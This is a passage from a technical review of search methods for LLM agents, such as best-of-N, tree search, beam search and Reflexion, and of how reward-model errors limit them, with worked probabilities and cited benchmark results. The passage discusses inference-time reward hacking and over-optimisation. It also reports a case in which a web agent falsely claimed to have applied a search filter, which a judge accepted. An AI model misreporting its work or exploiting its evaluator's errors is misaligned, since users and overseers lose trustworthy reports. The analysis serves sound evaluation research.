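| Spider | Tree search | 17 | 11 |
| Bird | Correction | 9 | 8 |
| Bird | Tree search | 12 | 12 |
| GSM8K | Correction | 30 | 18 |
| GSM8K | Tree search | 6 | 3 |

In 15 of the 29 scoring errors on Spider, iterative correction had already found the correct query. The query's score was too low to stop the loop, so the base model kept revising, and a later, wrong query scored higher and replaced it. Keeping the highest-scoring attempt would have preserved the correct sneakers in the Reflexion example, but it doesn't help when a wrong attempt scores higher than the correct one.

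Tree search usually went wrong earlier, when a wrong partial program got a high score and the planner kept extending it, hardly exploring the correct alternatives. More searching might have fixed some of the cases in the last column, but it would have taken even longer and produced more wrong programs that the scorer could overrate.

The 90% threshold is specific to this setup. ARMAP's tree search had the best average for three of four base models with reward models that were far from perfect. The threshold comes from tests on SQL and school mathematics, with a 13-billion-parameter base model and five samples at a time. In those tests, tree search on GSM8K covered only 100 problems, and gains over best-of-5 were statistically significant only with the oracle, for both complex planners on Spider and for correction on Bird. The simulated scorer's mistakes were random, whereas a real reward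 model tends to make the same mistake repeatedly.

### One check at the end or ten along the way

Best-of-N uses the reward model only once, after the attempts are complete. Tree search uses the scores to decide which attempts the agent completes, so a correct path must score well enough at every branch to be continued.

Suppose a shopping task takes ten decisions, and at each one the reward model has a 90% chance of keeping the right branch, independently of the others. The correct path survives all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For the path to survive 90% of the time, the reward model would need about a 99% chance of keeping the right branch at each decision.

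The damage is smaller when the task has several correct paths. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, give the general formula. If a check wrongly rejects a good branch with probability $\alpha$, a path with $M$ checks survives with probability $(1-\alpha)^M$. With $R$ such paths that fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is

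$$1 - \big(1 - (1-\alpha)^M\big)^R$$

In the shopping example, two paths raise the chance of survival from 35% to 58%, three raise it to 72% and five to 88%.

Keeping more branches at each decision also helps. Suppose the reward model ranks the right branch first 90% of the time and in the top two 98% of the time. A beam search that keeps two branches would preserve the correct path through all ten decisions about 82% of the time. MCTS can recover from more ranking errors because its exploration bonus can bring the planner back to a low-scoring branch. But with ten trajectories, the search may end before that happens.

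These figures assume that the reward model's errors are independent. If a reward model doesn't treat "sealed for wet weather" as meaning waterproof, it will underrate the right shoes at every step and on every path that leads to them. Such repeated errors compound less, because a model that scores the product page correctly once will probably do so again, but extra branches offer little protection against them.

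Wrongly rejecting a good branch is also much worse than wrongly keeping a bad one. Phua and colleagues measured the two errors separately on logic puzzles with 50 true-or-false variables. They used an exact solver to predict whether each partial solution could still succeed, then flipped some of its predictions.

| Share of verdicts flipped | Solved when good branches are rejected (%) | Solved when dead ends are kept (%) |
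|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 96.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 100 |
| 20% | 55.9 | 100 |
| 30% | 17.4 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |

Keeping a dead end only slowed the search, because it eventually reached a contradiction and backtracked. A web agent may get no clear sign that it has reached a dead end, and a small search budget can run out while it explores one. Even so, a planner that discards branches permanently should probably use a low threshold for keeping them.

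Tree search in the CodeLlama experiment may also have needed such an accurate scorer partly because it gave each step the highest score among the finished programs that followed. Suppose a line of Python makes a correct answer impossible, and the base model finishes the program five times. With $\tau = 0.9$, the chance that at least one of the five wrong programs gets a perfect score by mistake is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. With $\tau = 0.8$, it is 67%.

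### Going back after a misleading score

Small errors can add up even if the planner never discards anything. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a planner that writes a sequence one step at a time. It picks each step at random, in proportion to the base model's probability for the step times the scorer's estimate of how well the result will turn out.

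In one example, a valid sequence may contain the letters a and b but not c, and the scorer overrates every partial sequence that ends in a by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. The planner then writes too many a's. For sequences of length $H$, the distance between its output distribution and the correct one grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, until the two are almost entirely different. To keep the distortion the same in a sequence 100 times as long, the scorer's error would have to be ten times smaller.

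Their solution lets the planner undo its last step. The weight for going back is the estimated value of the current partial sequence, and the weight for each new step is its probability times the estimated value of the result. Suppose the current value is 0.5 and there are two equally likely next steps, with values of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights are 0.5 for going back, 0.4 for the better step and 0.1 for the worse one. If both next steps are instead worth only 0.1, the weights become 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, and when the planner moves, it goes back 83% of the time. The search therefore soon leaves a partial sequence whose value was overestimated.

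Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this removes the distortion for sequences of any length if the step scores are within a constant factor of the true values and the planner has access to the true result of each finished sequence. The running time grows roughly as the cube of the sequence length. Without the true results, some error remains, but it no longer builds up in the same way.

Backtracking can help even when a score arrives one step late. The score can't guide the choice of the next action, but it can show that the last one was a mistake. Web agents often face this situation because a link may look promising until its page loads. However, like other tree searches, the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and the researchers tested it only on generating text and code.

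### How accurate reward models for agents are now

Tree search depends on judging single steps. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge them for agents that call software tools. Each of the 984 test cases contains the history of an attempt, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. In one case, the user wants to copy some files. The wrong action gives a full file path to the copy command, which only works on files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first.

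The best of the 17 models tested averaged 78.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained with reinforcement learning on cases from two of the benchmark's four sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 75.1% and GPT-5 74.4%. Four reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, so their training barely transferred to tool use.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly in 93.0% of cases from one source and 45.9% from another. Haiku and GPT-5 had also helped check which test cases were valid, which may have favoured them slightly. A reward model that was right 78.6% of the time would keep a correct path through ten independent decisions only 9% of the time. That is too pessimistic for most real searches, because the benchmark's wrong actions are deliberately hard to spot, but it is far below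 the 99% in the shopping example.

Judging a finished attempt seems to be easier. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with experts who labeled 1,302 attempts by web agents as successes or failures. Its main measure was precision, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and its recall, the share of real successes that it accepted, was 83.1%.

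The judges tended to accept the agent's claims. In one attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the basket, but the judge reported a purchase.

The benchmarks' own programmed checks more often made the opposite error, rejecting successful attempts. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of successes. One check rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park. Reported success rates for web agents may therefore be too low, and a reward model that disagrees with the official check isn't always wrong.

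Judges have improved since. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current models on 292 AgentRewardBench attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.3% precision but only 54.3% recall, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 81.1% precision and 65.2% recall. Some of the gain in precision since GPT-4o therefore comes from stricter judging. In a Reflexion loop, a judge like Opus would rarely accept a failure, but it would send back almost half of the correct attempts, which the agent might then spoil.

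AUC measures how well a judge ranks successes above failures, regardless of the cutoff it uses to separate them. Opus reached 0.933 and GPT-5.6 reached 0.918. Decision models, Subramanian's main subject, came close and are much cheaper. They answer a fixed question with a probability and generate no text. The best of them scored 0.921 on these attempts, and one with 4 billion parameters scored 0.887. A cheap scorer is especially useful in tree search, which needs many scores.

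AUC is a poor guide to how well a judge ranks attempts at the same task, so an AUC of 0.93 doesn't mean that the judge has passed the 90% threshold. The result also applies only to finished attempts by web agents.

Current models can do far worse on other kinds of work. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 203 attempts at tasks such as office work, robotics and cybersecurity, for which the agents had written instructions called skills. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.6%. Sonnet accepted 91.5% of the successes, but about three quarters of the attempts it accepted had failed.

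Giving Sonnet tools to inspect the files barely changed its balanced accuracy, which was 56.8% with them. A written guide on what to check, which the researchers refined using the judge's earlier mistakes, raised this to 63.4%. *AJ-Bench* (2026), however, found that judges with tools to inspect the environment consistently beat judges without them, across 516 attempts at search, data and computer-use tasks.

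### Does benchmark accuracy predict better search?

Li and colleagues checked whether reward models that did well on their benchmark also helped an agent more. They used several reward models to choose among eight candidates on two of the tool-use benchmarks. Accuracy correlated strongly with improvement, and models below 50% accuracy often made results worse. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) found something similar for training, where the more accurate of two reward models produced the better search agent.

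The choice of scorer matters. In AgentV-RL's tests on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues used 17 different scorers to choose among 128 solutions, and accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 79.0%. Pairwise accuracy is a good way to rule out the worst scorers.

Pairwise ranking accuracy is less reliable for choosing between two good reward models. In the database experiments, GPT-3.5 with execution results ranked pairs more accurately than the fine-tuned CodeLlama (90.0% versus 88.5% on Spider, and 89.2% versus 85.1% on Bird). Yet CodeLlama gave better final results in five of the six combinations of planner and dataset.

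A large difference in pairwise accuracy can also lead to a much smaller difference in how often models pick a correct answer. Without execution results, GPT-4 Turbo ranked 76.5% of Spider pairs correctly and the original CodeLlama 13B ranked 58.2%. When choosing from the full set of candidate queries for each question, GPT-4 Turbo picked a correct one 63.0% of the time and CodeLlama 57.0%. The gap fell from 18 points to 6, largely because the candidates for many questions were all correct or all wrong.

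A scorer with low accuracy can still help a lot. With the refined guide, the judge in *SkillTV-Bench* was right about only 58.6% of the attempts. Labelling every attempt a failure would have been about 77% accurate, because fewer than a quarter had succeeded. But when the judge selected from ten stored attempts per task, the success rate rose from 22.9% to 45.5%. For this, it only had to favour successes over failures at the same task. Han and colleagues had also kept only tasks with some of each, which leaves more room for selection than a typical benchmark does.

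All of this evidence on agents comes from choosing among candidates or from training, not from tree search. A benchmark score may predict less in tree search, because it usually gives every step equal weight, while tree search depends most on the early steps, which are also the hardest to judge. *SRR-Judge* (2026) studied agents that search for answers and found that every LLM judge's rating of the first step predicted whether the final answer would be correct less well than its rating of the last step.

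## Where the gains level off

A planner's results eventually stop improving as its budget grows, for one of three reasons. The base model may be unable to do the task, the reward model may score a bad attempt above a good one, or later attempts may differ little from earlier ones.

A researcher can find out which reason applies by plotting coverage and the success rate of the returned attempts against the number of attempts. If coverage keeps rising while the returned attempts get no better, the reward model is failing to select the successful ones. If coverage is flat, a better reward model won't help much.

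### When coverage stops rising

The command-line agents that Wu and colleagues trained show how much coverage depends on the base model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 6.25% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt, and its coverage hardly rose with sixteen attempts. No untrained model in the same family, up to 32 billion parameters, reached 35% coverage. After training, the 7B model solved 23.0% with one attempt and gained far more from each additional attempt.

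A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, solved 37.5% with one attempt, but its coverage grew little after the fourth. The trained 32B model began at a similar level, and its coverage was still growing at sixteen attempts. So a model's single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to how long its gains will last.

The larger model may have been unable to do the remaining tasks, or its attempts may have been too alike. Wu and colleagues' curves are consistent with both explanations. A simple test would be to raise the agent's sampling temperature or have another model make some of the attempts. If coverage rises, the earlier attempts were too similar.

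### A reward model with a 10% error rate

Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and the reward model accepts 90% of the successful attempts and 10% of the failed ones. The planner returns a random accepted attempt, or any attempt if the reward model accepts none.

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are good, and the reward model accepts 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 bad ones. Then 18 of the 26 accepted attempts, or 69%, are good. Sampling more attempts makes it more likely that the reward model accepts at least one, but it doesn't change that proportion.

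| Attempts | Coverage | Returned success | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 13 |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 23 |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 30 |

In general, let $p$ be the success rate of one attempt, $c$ the share of good attempts that the reward model accepts and $f$ the share of bad ones. The ceiling is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

Accepting every good attempt would raise the ceiling only from 69% to 71%. Halving the share of bad attempts accepted, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 82%, and cutting that share to 1% would raise it to 96%. If the reward model rejects a good attempt, the planner can usually try again, but if the reward model accepts a bad one, that attempt may go straight to the user.

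The ceiling also depends on how hard the task is, even if the reward model's error rates stay the same.

| Success of one attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 54% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| 5% | 17% | 25% | 31% | 32% |

Gains continue the longest on the hardest task, but they level off at the lowest point. With twenty attempts, coverage is 64%, and the planner returns a good attempt about half as often.

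A graded score can do better than this, because the planner can pick the highest-scoring of the accepted attempts instead of a random one. More attempts then keep helping for as long as higher scores mean a better chance of success. (If the very highest scores go mostly to mistakes, more attempts make the results worse.)

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short Python problems. A model wrote programs until one passed the benchmark's standard tests. They then ran that program on a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also wrongly turned every number into a whole number, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

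Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no amount of resampling would have let the models catch up. The formula predicts part of this, because a lower $p$ lowers the ceiling on accuracy even when the tests catch the same share of mistakes.

The researchers then penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a set number of points, and finding nothing earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though extra computing carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

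It may seem odd that the tenth attempt should be riskier than the first, since the model has no memory of its earlier attempts. The reason is that easy problems drop out early. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the problems as easy, with an average success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. These values give the following chances that each attempt ends the search:

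| Attempt | Ends the search with a correct program | Ends it with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining problems are hard, and the search is more likely to end with a wrong program than a correct one. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the model should stop after two attempts.

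Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong programs, so the curve flattens but doesn't turn down. But a shopping agent that buys the wrong sneakers leaves its user worse off, so a budget chosen on a benchmark may be too large for real use.

The best limit on attempts also varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, wrong programs became more common only gradually, which allowed many more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. The results apply most directly to planners that stop at the first accepted attempt, such as Reflexion or best-of-N with early stopping.

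### Working longer on one attempt

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) looked for these limits in agents given many kinds of tasks. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, takes 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, tool use and reasoning over long documents. The agent has the same pool of 301 tools for every task and must work out which ones are relevant. All ten models tested performed 7% to 31% worse, in relative terms, than when they had only the tools for one kind of task.

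The researchers gave five of the models larger budgets. In one experiment, each agent worked on a single attempt until its context, meaning all the text accumulated so far, reached a set length. If the agent tried to finish early, the system prompted it to continue. The table shows the five models' average results, in percent.

| Context budget (tokens) | Search | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
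| 64,000 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 45.3 |
| 80,000 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 41.3 |
| 96,000 | 17.0 | 19.5 | 42.4 |
| 112,000 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 39.1 |
| 128,000 | 19.3 | 15.3 | 36.5 |

Coding scores improved up to 96,000 tokens and then lost most of the gain, while tool use was best at the smallest budget. The average on reasoning tasks rose from 36.0 at 128,000 tokens, where those tasks began, to a peak of 40.5 at 160,000. Individual models differed widely. On tool use, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9 to 30.3 over the range in the table, but DeepSeek-R1 rose from 36.2 to 47.7 before declining.

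The researchers compared results on the same tasks at neighbouring budgets to separate real gains from noise. They placed the plateau at the largest budget that still brought a statistically significant improvement. For Qwen3-235B on search, this was 112,000 tokens.

In another test, closer to Reflexion, GPT-5 checked the agent's work and the agent revised it. With this feedback, Qwen3-235B's coding score rose from 13.9 at the smallest budget to 28.0 at the third, then fell to 23.1 at the fifth. Without it, the score rose from 13.9 to 27.7, then fell to 18.4, so the feedback reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

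Li and colleagues see the plateau as an inherent limitation of longer interaction, but their set-up probably exaggerates it, because agents had to keep working after finding the right answer and could then only lose it. A planner that kept its best-scoring answer could avoid some of this loss, if its reward model gave the right answer the top score. Each budget also used a new run, so some of the variation between budgets is due to chance.

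### Choosing among separate attempts

In the other experiment, the same five models attempted each task independently up to four times. Each model then compared its own attempts two at a time, keeping the one it preferred, until one was left. The figures are again percentages averaged over the five models.

| Tasks | One attempt | Coverage with four | Chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1 | 29.7 | 24.2 |
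| Coding | 16.8 | 30.0 | 25.2 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 58.7 | 42.7 |
| Tool use | 52.3 | 66.4 | 52.2 |

Across the four kinds of task, coverage rose by 14.6 points and the success rate of the chosen attempts rose by 4.5, so the models captured about 30% of the possible gain. They captured none of it on tool use, where DeepSeek-V3.2's coverage rose from 60.1 to 80.9 but the success rate of its chosen attempts fell from 60.1 to 56.0.

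GPT-5 also judged the attempts, and its results stayed below coverage, often even below the success rate of a single attempt. On search, the models got 19.1% of the tasks right with one attempt, but GPT-5 scored only 6.4%. Any planner that had to return that one attempt would have scored 19.1%. The measure apparently counts a correct attempt only when GPT-5 declares it correct. GPT-5 therefore rejected about two thirds of the correct search attempts, but its score understates how well it would do if it had to pick one.

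Li and colleagues suggest that models judge their own work more easily because it follows familiar patterns. They may be right, but a strict judge would produce the same numbers.

The researchers tested two of the models with up to sixteen attempts on coding and tool use. Coverage kept rising and the gap remained. Majority voting gained less and less, while pairwise comparison started lower but improved faster as the number of attempts grew. Four attempts may therefore be too few to show how well pairwise comparison can perform.

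Selection can be the main limit even with only two attempts. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retries a failed task once, using feedback from the first attempt, and submits whichever attempt its judges score higher. The paper compares this with always picking the better attempt and finds that the remaining room for improvement is in the selection.

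### How long a reward model keeps helping

The quality of the reward model affects how many attempts are worth making. Xia and colleagues tested their three scorers on the PDDL planning games with increasing numbers of attempts. Results kept improving with the reward model trained on explicit step values, but eventually declined with the implicit reward model. The prompted judge gained little, partly because it had to read all the attempts together, which eventually exceeded its input limit.

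A planner's score can rise with more attempts and still be lower than that of a single attempt. With five attempts, the explicit model was 4.4 points below greedy decoding on PDDL.

Scorers differ in a similar way in software repair. When Sun and colleagues used Jain and colleagues' reward model to choose among patches, results leveled off at around five attempts. With another earlier model, results fluctuated after three. With Sun and colleagues' own scorer, which has the advantage of reading the hidden tests, results were still improving at eight.

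One reason for early plateaus is that the scores of competing attempts can be very close. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines the scores a GPT-5.6 model gave to five attempts at each of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks. Every task had both successful and failed attempts. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and for 14 of the tasks it was below 0.02. With gaps this small, random variation can easily change which attempt scores highest.

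Suppose a good attempt deserves a score 0.05 higher than a bad one, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The good attempt then gets the higher score about 64% of the time. If the judge scores each attempt 16 times and the planner uses the averages, this rises to about 92%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated scoring, a finer scale and separate scores for separate criteria all improve best-of-N on long tasks.

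### Beam search falls behind plain sampling

When the reward model guides the search, its mistakes also affect coverage. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter base models on the GSM8K word problems and the harder competition problems of MATH.

The beam search tried eight possible next steps from each partial solution. One scorer, an outcome value model, estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer. The other, a process reward model, judged whether the steps were correct. The researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions. They measured coverage, counting a problem as solved if any of those solutions was right, so the comparison did not include choosing a final answer.

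Beam search was well ahead with one finished solution. On GSM8K with the process reward model, it led by more than 20 points, but plain sampling had overtaken it by the time there were 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH with the outcome value model, plain sampling took the lead at 4 solutions and was around 20 points ahead at 32.

The table shows beam search's lead, in percentage points, on MATH with the base model DeepSeekMath. In the last row, the base model and scorers were trained without the hardest problems.

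| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With large budgets, beam search therefore did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where users would most want search to help. The comparison also favors beam search, because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

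To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by the outcome value model. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had valid partial solutions available at every step it reached, but at some step the value model ranked them all too low to be kept. This error was most common when only a small share of the candidates was valid. In the remaining failures, the base model produced no valid partial solution at some step.

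The researchers then kept candidates at random, with higher scores making a candidate more likely to survive:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the candidate's score and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. With $\tau = 10$, a candidate that scores 0.9 is only about 8% more likely to be drawn than one that scores 0.1. Yet this almost random choice kept a valid partial solution more often than ranking by score did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar level 5 problems.

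The solutions with the highest scores were probably too similar, so one scoring error could eliminate every valid solution at once. But Yu and colleagues measured only whether valid solutions remained after each selection, so it isn't clear how many more problems the random version would solve.

Completing each partial solution once and scoring the finished result also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, but required generating much more text. This fits the evidence from agents that finished attempts are easier to judge than partial ones.

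The experiment doesn't show that plain sampling would give a user more correct answers, because a planner would still have to choose among the 32 solutions, perhaps with the same unreliable scorer. The experiment also covers only mathematics and beam search. A single bad score should do less harm in MCTS, because the search can return to neglected branches.

### How large a budget is worth paying for

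The studies used different models and tasks, so the figures below are rough.

| Planner | Task and scorer | Where the gains slow |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Software repair, earlier learned reward models | About 3 to 5 attempts in one comparison |
| Best-of-N | Software repair, scorer that reads the hidden tests | Still rising at 8 |
| Retry until accepted | Short Python problems, incomplete tests, errors cost 4 times what a success earns | 5 attempts or fewer |
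| Beam search | School mathematics, process reward model | Plain sampling ahead by 16 solutions |
| Beam search | Competition mathematics, outcome value model | Plain sampling ahead from 4 solutions |
| Reflective MCTS | Web tasks on a classifieds site, prompted judge | Still rising at 15 nodes per tree |
| Adaptive tree search | Competitive programming, executed tests | With DeepSeek-V3, ahead of other planners only beyond 64 calls |
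| One long attempt | Coding on General AgentBench, no scorer | About 96,000 tokens |

For best-of-N with a learned reward model, five to ten attempts seems a sensible budget. Pan and colleagues' software agent gained 9.2 points from its first eight attempts and only 2.2 from the next eight. Larger budgets can still help, as they did when Shum and colleagues chose among 32 attempts, but a developer should check that the returned attempts are improving along with coverage.

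No comparable figure exists for Reflexion. The original agent kept improving for up to 12 trials in simulated households, but it did not improve over four trials on WebShop. For tree search, the number of nodes is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions were tried at each node and how accurate the scores were.

The sampling budget can also be too small to help. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a base model propose several actions at every turn and a stronger LLM choose one to run. On Terminal-Bench, two candidates per turn did about as well as one, while four or eight brought gains of 5% to 10%.

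The selector doesn't have to be right at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues proved that the agent does at least as well as the base model alone if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \ge 0$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the chosen action under the base model, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. Good choices can make up for bad ones. But the selectors solved 82% and 88% of the tasks when they acted alone, compared with 47% and 73% for the base models. Anyone who can afford to consult such a selector at every turn should consider letting it do the task.

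Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, give a formula that helps explain what moves the plateau. If the scores and the true quality of the attempts are roughly normally distributed, the expected quality of the attempt that best-of-N returns is

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality, $\sigma$ is how much the attempts vary, $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $c$ is a constant. The number of attempts enters only through the square root of its logarithm, which grows very slowly. With exact values for the normal distribution, doubling the gain from five attempts takes about 60. Doubling $\rho$ achieves the same with the original five.

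Zhang and He tested the formula on writing headlines, reviews and other texts in a user's style, with up to 30 candidates. Ordinary reward models sometimes did no better than choosing at random. A reward model that also learned the uncertainty of each prediction kept improving as candidates were added, and closed 51% to 84% of the gap to an oracle. The formula fits pass-or-fail agent tasks less well, because their success rate can't exceed 100%.

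Training the reward model on more data has improved agents' results at a fixed budget. With best-of-5 across nine tasks, Xia and colleagues' explicit model scored 57.6 after training on about 4,000 states and 61.5 after training on the full set of roughly 48,000. The score rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off.

More varied attempts increase $\sigma$, as when CodeMonkeys chose among patches from several systems. Raising the temperature is less certain to help, because it can also lower $\mu$.

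Running tests can make an even larger difference. In the Terminal-Bench experiments with three strong models, the success rate rose by almost ten percentage points when the benchmark's tests were used instead of the model's own judgement to choose among five independent attempts. The agents had already produced the extra correct solutions, so making more attempts would have been an inefficient way to make up for poor selection.

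Easier tasks plateau sooner and at a higher level. A planner can save money by stopping early on them, but it shouldn't automatically spend the savings on the hardest tasks. If the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and the reward model accepts 10% of the failures, most accepted attempts will be wrong however many it makes. Extra attempts usually help most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the agent often fails but an accepted attempt is still likely to be right.

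## When search exploits the reward model's errors

A planner that returns the highest-scoring attempt favours both good attempts and those that the reward model has overrated. Suppose ten attempts at the sneaker task are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average, or about 0.25 with a hundred attempts. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed what the item is worth.

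Random errors like these waste some of the search but don't make the results worse. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and the error averages zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an attempt with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

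where $\mu$ is the average quality. If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the score is real, so better scores still mean better attempts. Over-optimisation, in which more search raises the score while true success stalls or falls, needs a different kind of error. For success to fall, the reward model has to be especially wrong about the attempts it scores highest.

### One misleading attempt in a hundred

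Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts succeed, and 1% are failures that the reward model scores above every success. In one of these failures, the agent might be asked for waterproof shoes and choose a canvas pair whose seller has filled the product page with popular search terms, including "waterproof". The reward model ranks all the other attempts perfectly.

Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains at least one success and no misleading attempt. The probability of this is

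$$0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

The first term is the chance that no attempt is misleading. The second removes the cases in which every attempt is an ordinary failure.

| Attempts | Searches with a misleading attempt | Coverage | Returned success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% | 81% |
| 14 | 13% | 96% | 83% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% | 61% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 37% |
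| 300 | 95% | 100% | 5% |

The success rate peaks at 14 attempts. After that, an extra attempt is more likely to turn a successful search into a failed one than the reverse, although the average reward-model score of the selected attempt keeps rising. The success rate can never exceed $0.99^N$, so it approaches zero as the number of attempts, $N$, grows. If the reward model scored some failures only as high as the successes, and not higher, the success rate would level off without declining.

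The best number of attempts depends on the task. If only 2% of attempts succeed, the overall success rate peaks at 39% with about 54 attempts. A planner that uses the same $N$ for every task will therefore stop too early on some and too late on others.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Researchers often measure the strength of a search by how much it changes the distribution of attempts from the base model's, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the planner's probability of returning an attempt and the base model's probability of producing it, averaged over the attempts the planner returns.

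For best-of-N there is a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's attempts that score below the returned one. For a single random attempt, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so if no two attempts tie, the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 for ten attempts, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues treated it as exact. If the base model produces only two different attempts, each half of the time, best-of-100 almost always returns the better one. The true divergence is then about 0.7, well below the formula's 3.6.

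The bound does not depend on the quality of the reward model. Ranking attempts alphabetically would move the distribution as far as ranking them with a perfect reward model, so the distance measures how hard the planner has searched, not whether the results improved. Gao and colleagues also warn against using this distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-N does for the same improvement.

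The formula also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to Reflexion or tree search. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that choosing among blocks of text as the model writes can match the trade-offs of ordinary best-of-N with an $N$ ten times smaller. Tree search also selects among partial attempts, so it may start to over-optimise after fewer trajectories than best-of-N, particularly if it keeps the maximum score at each node.

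### The first measurements

Over-optimisation was a familiar problem by 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required very many human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used them to select among answers from a GPT-3 model.

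The true score first rose and then fell as $N$ grew. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single answer followed the curve

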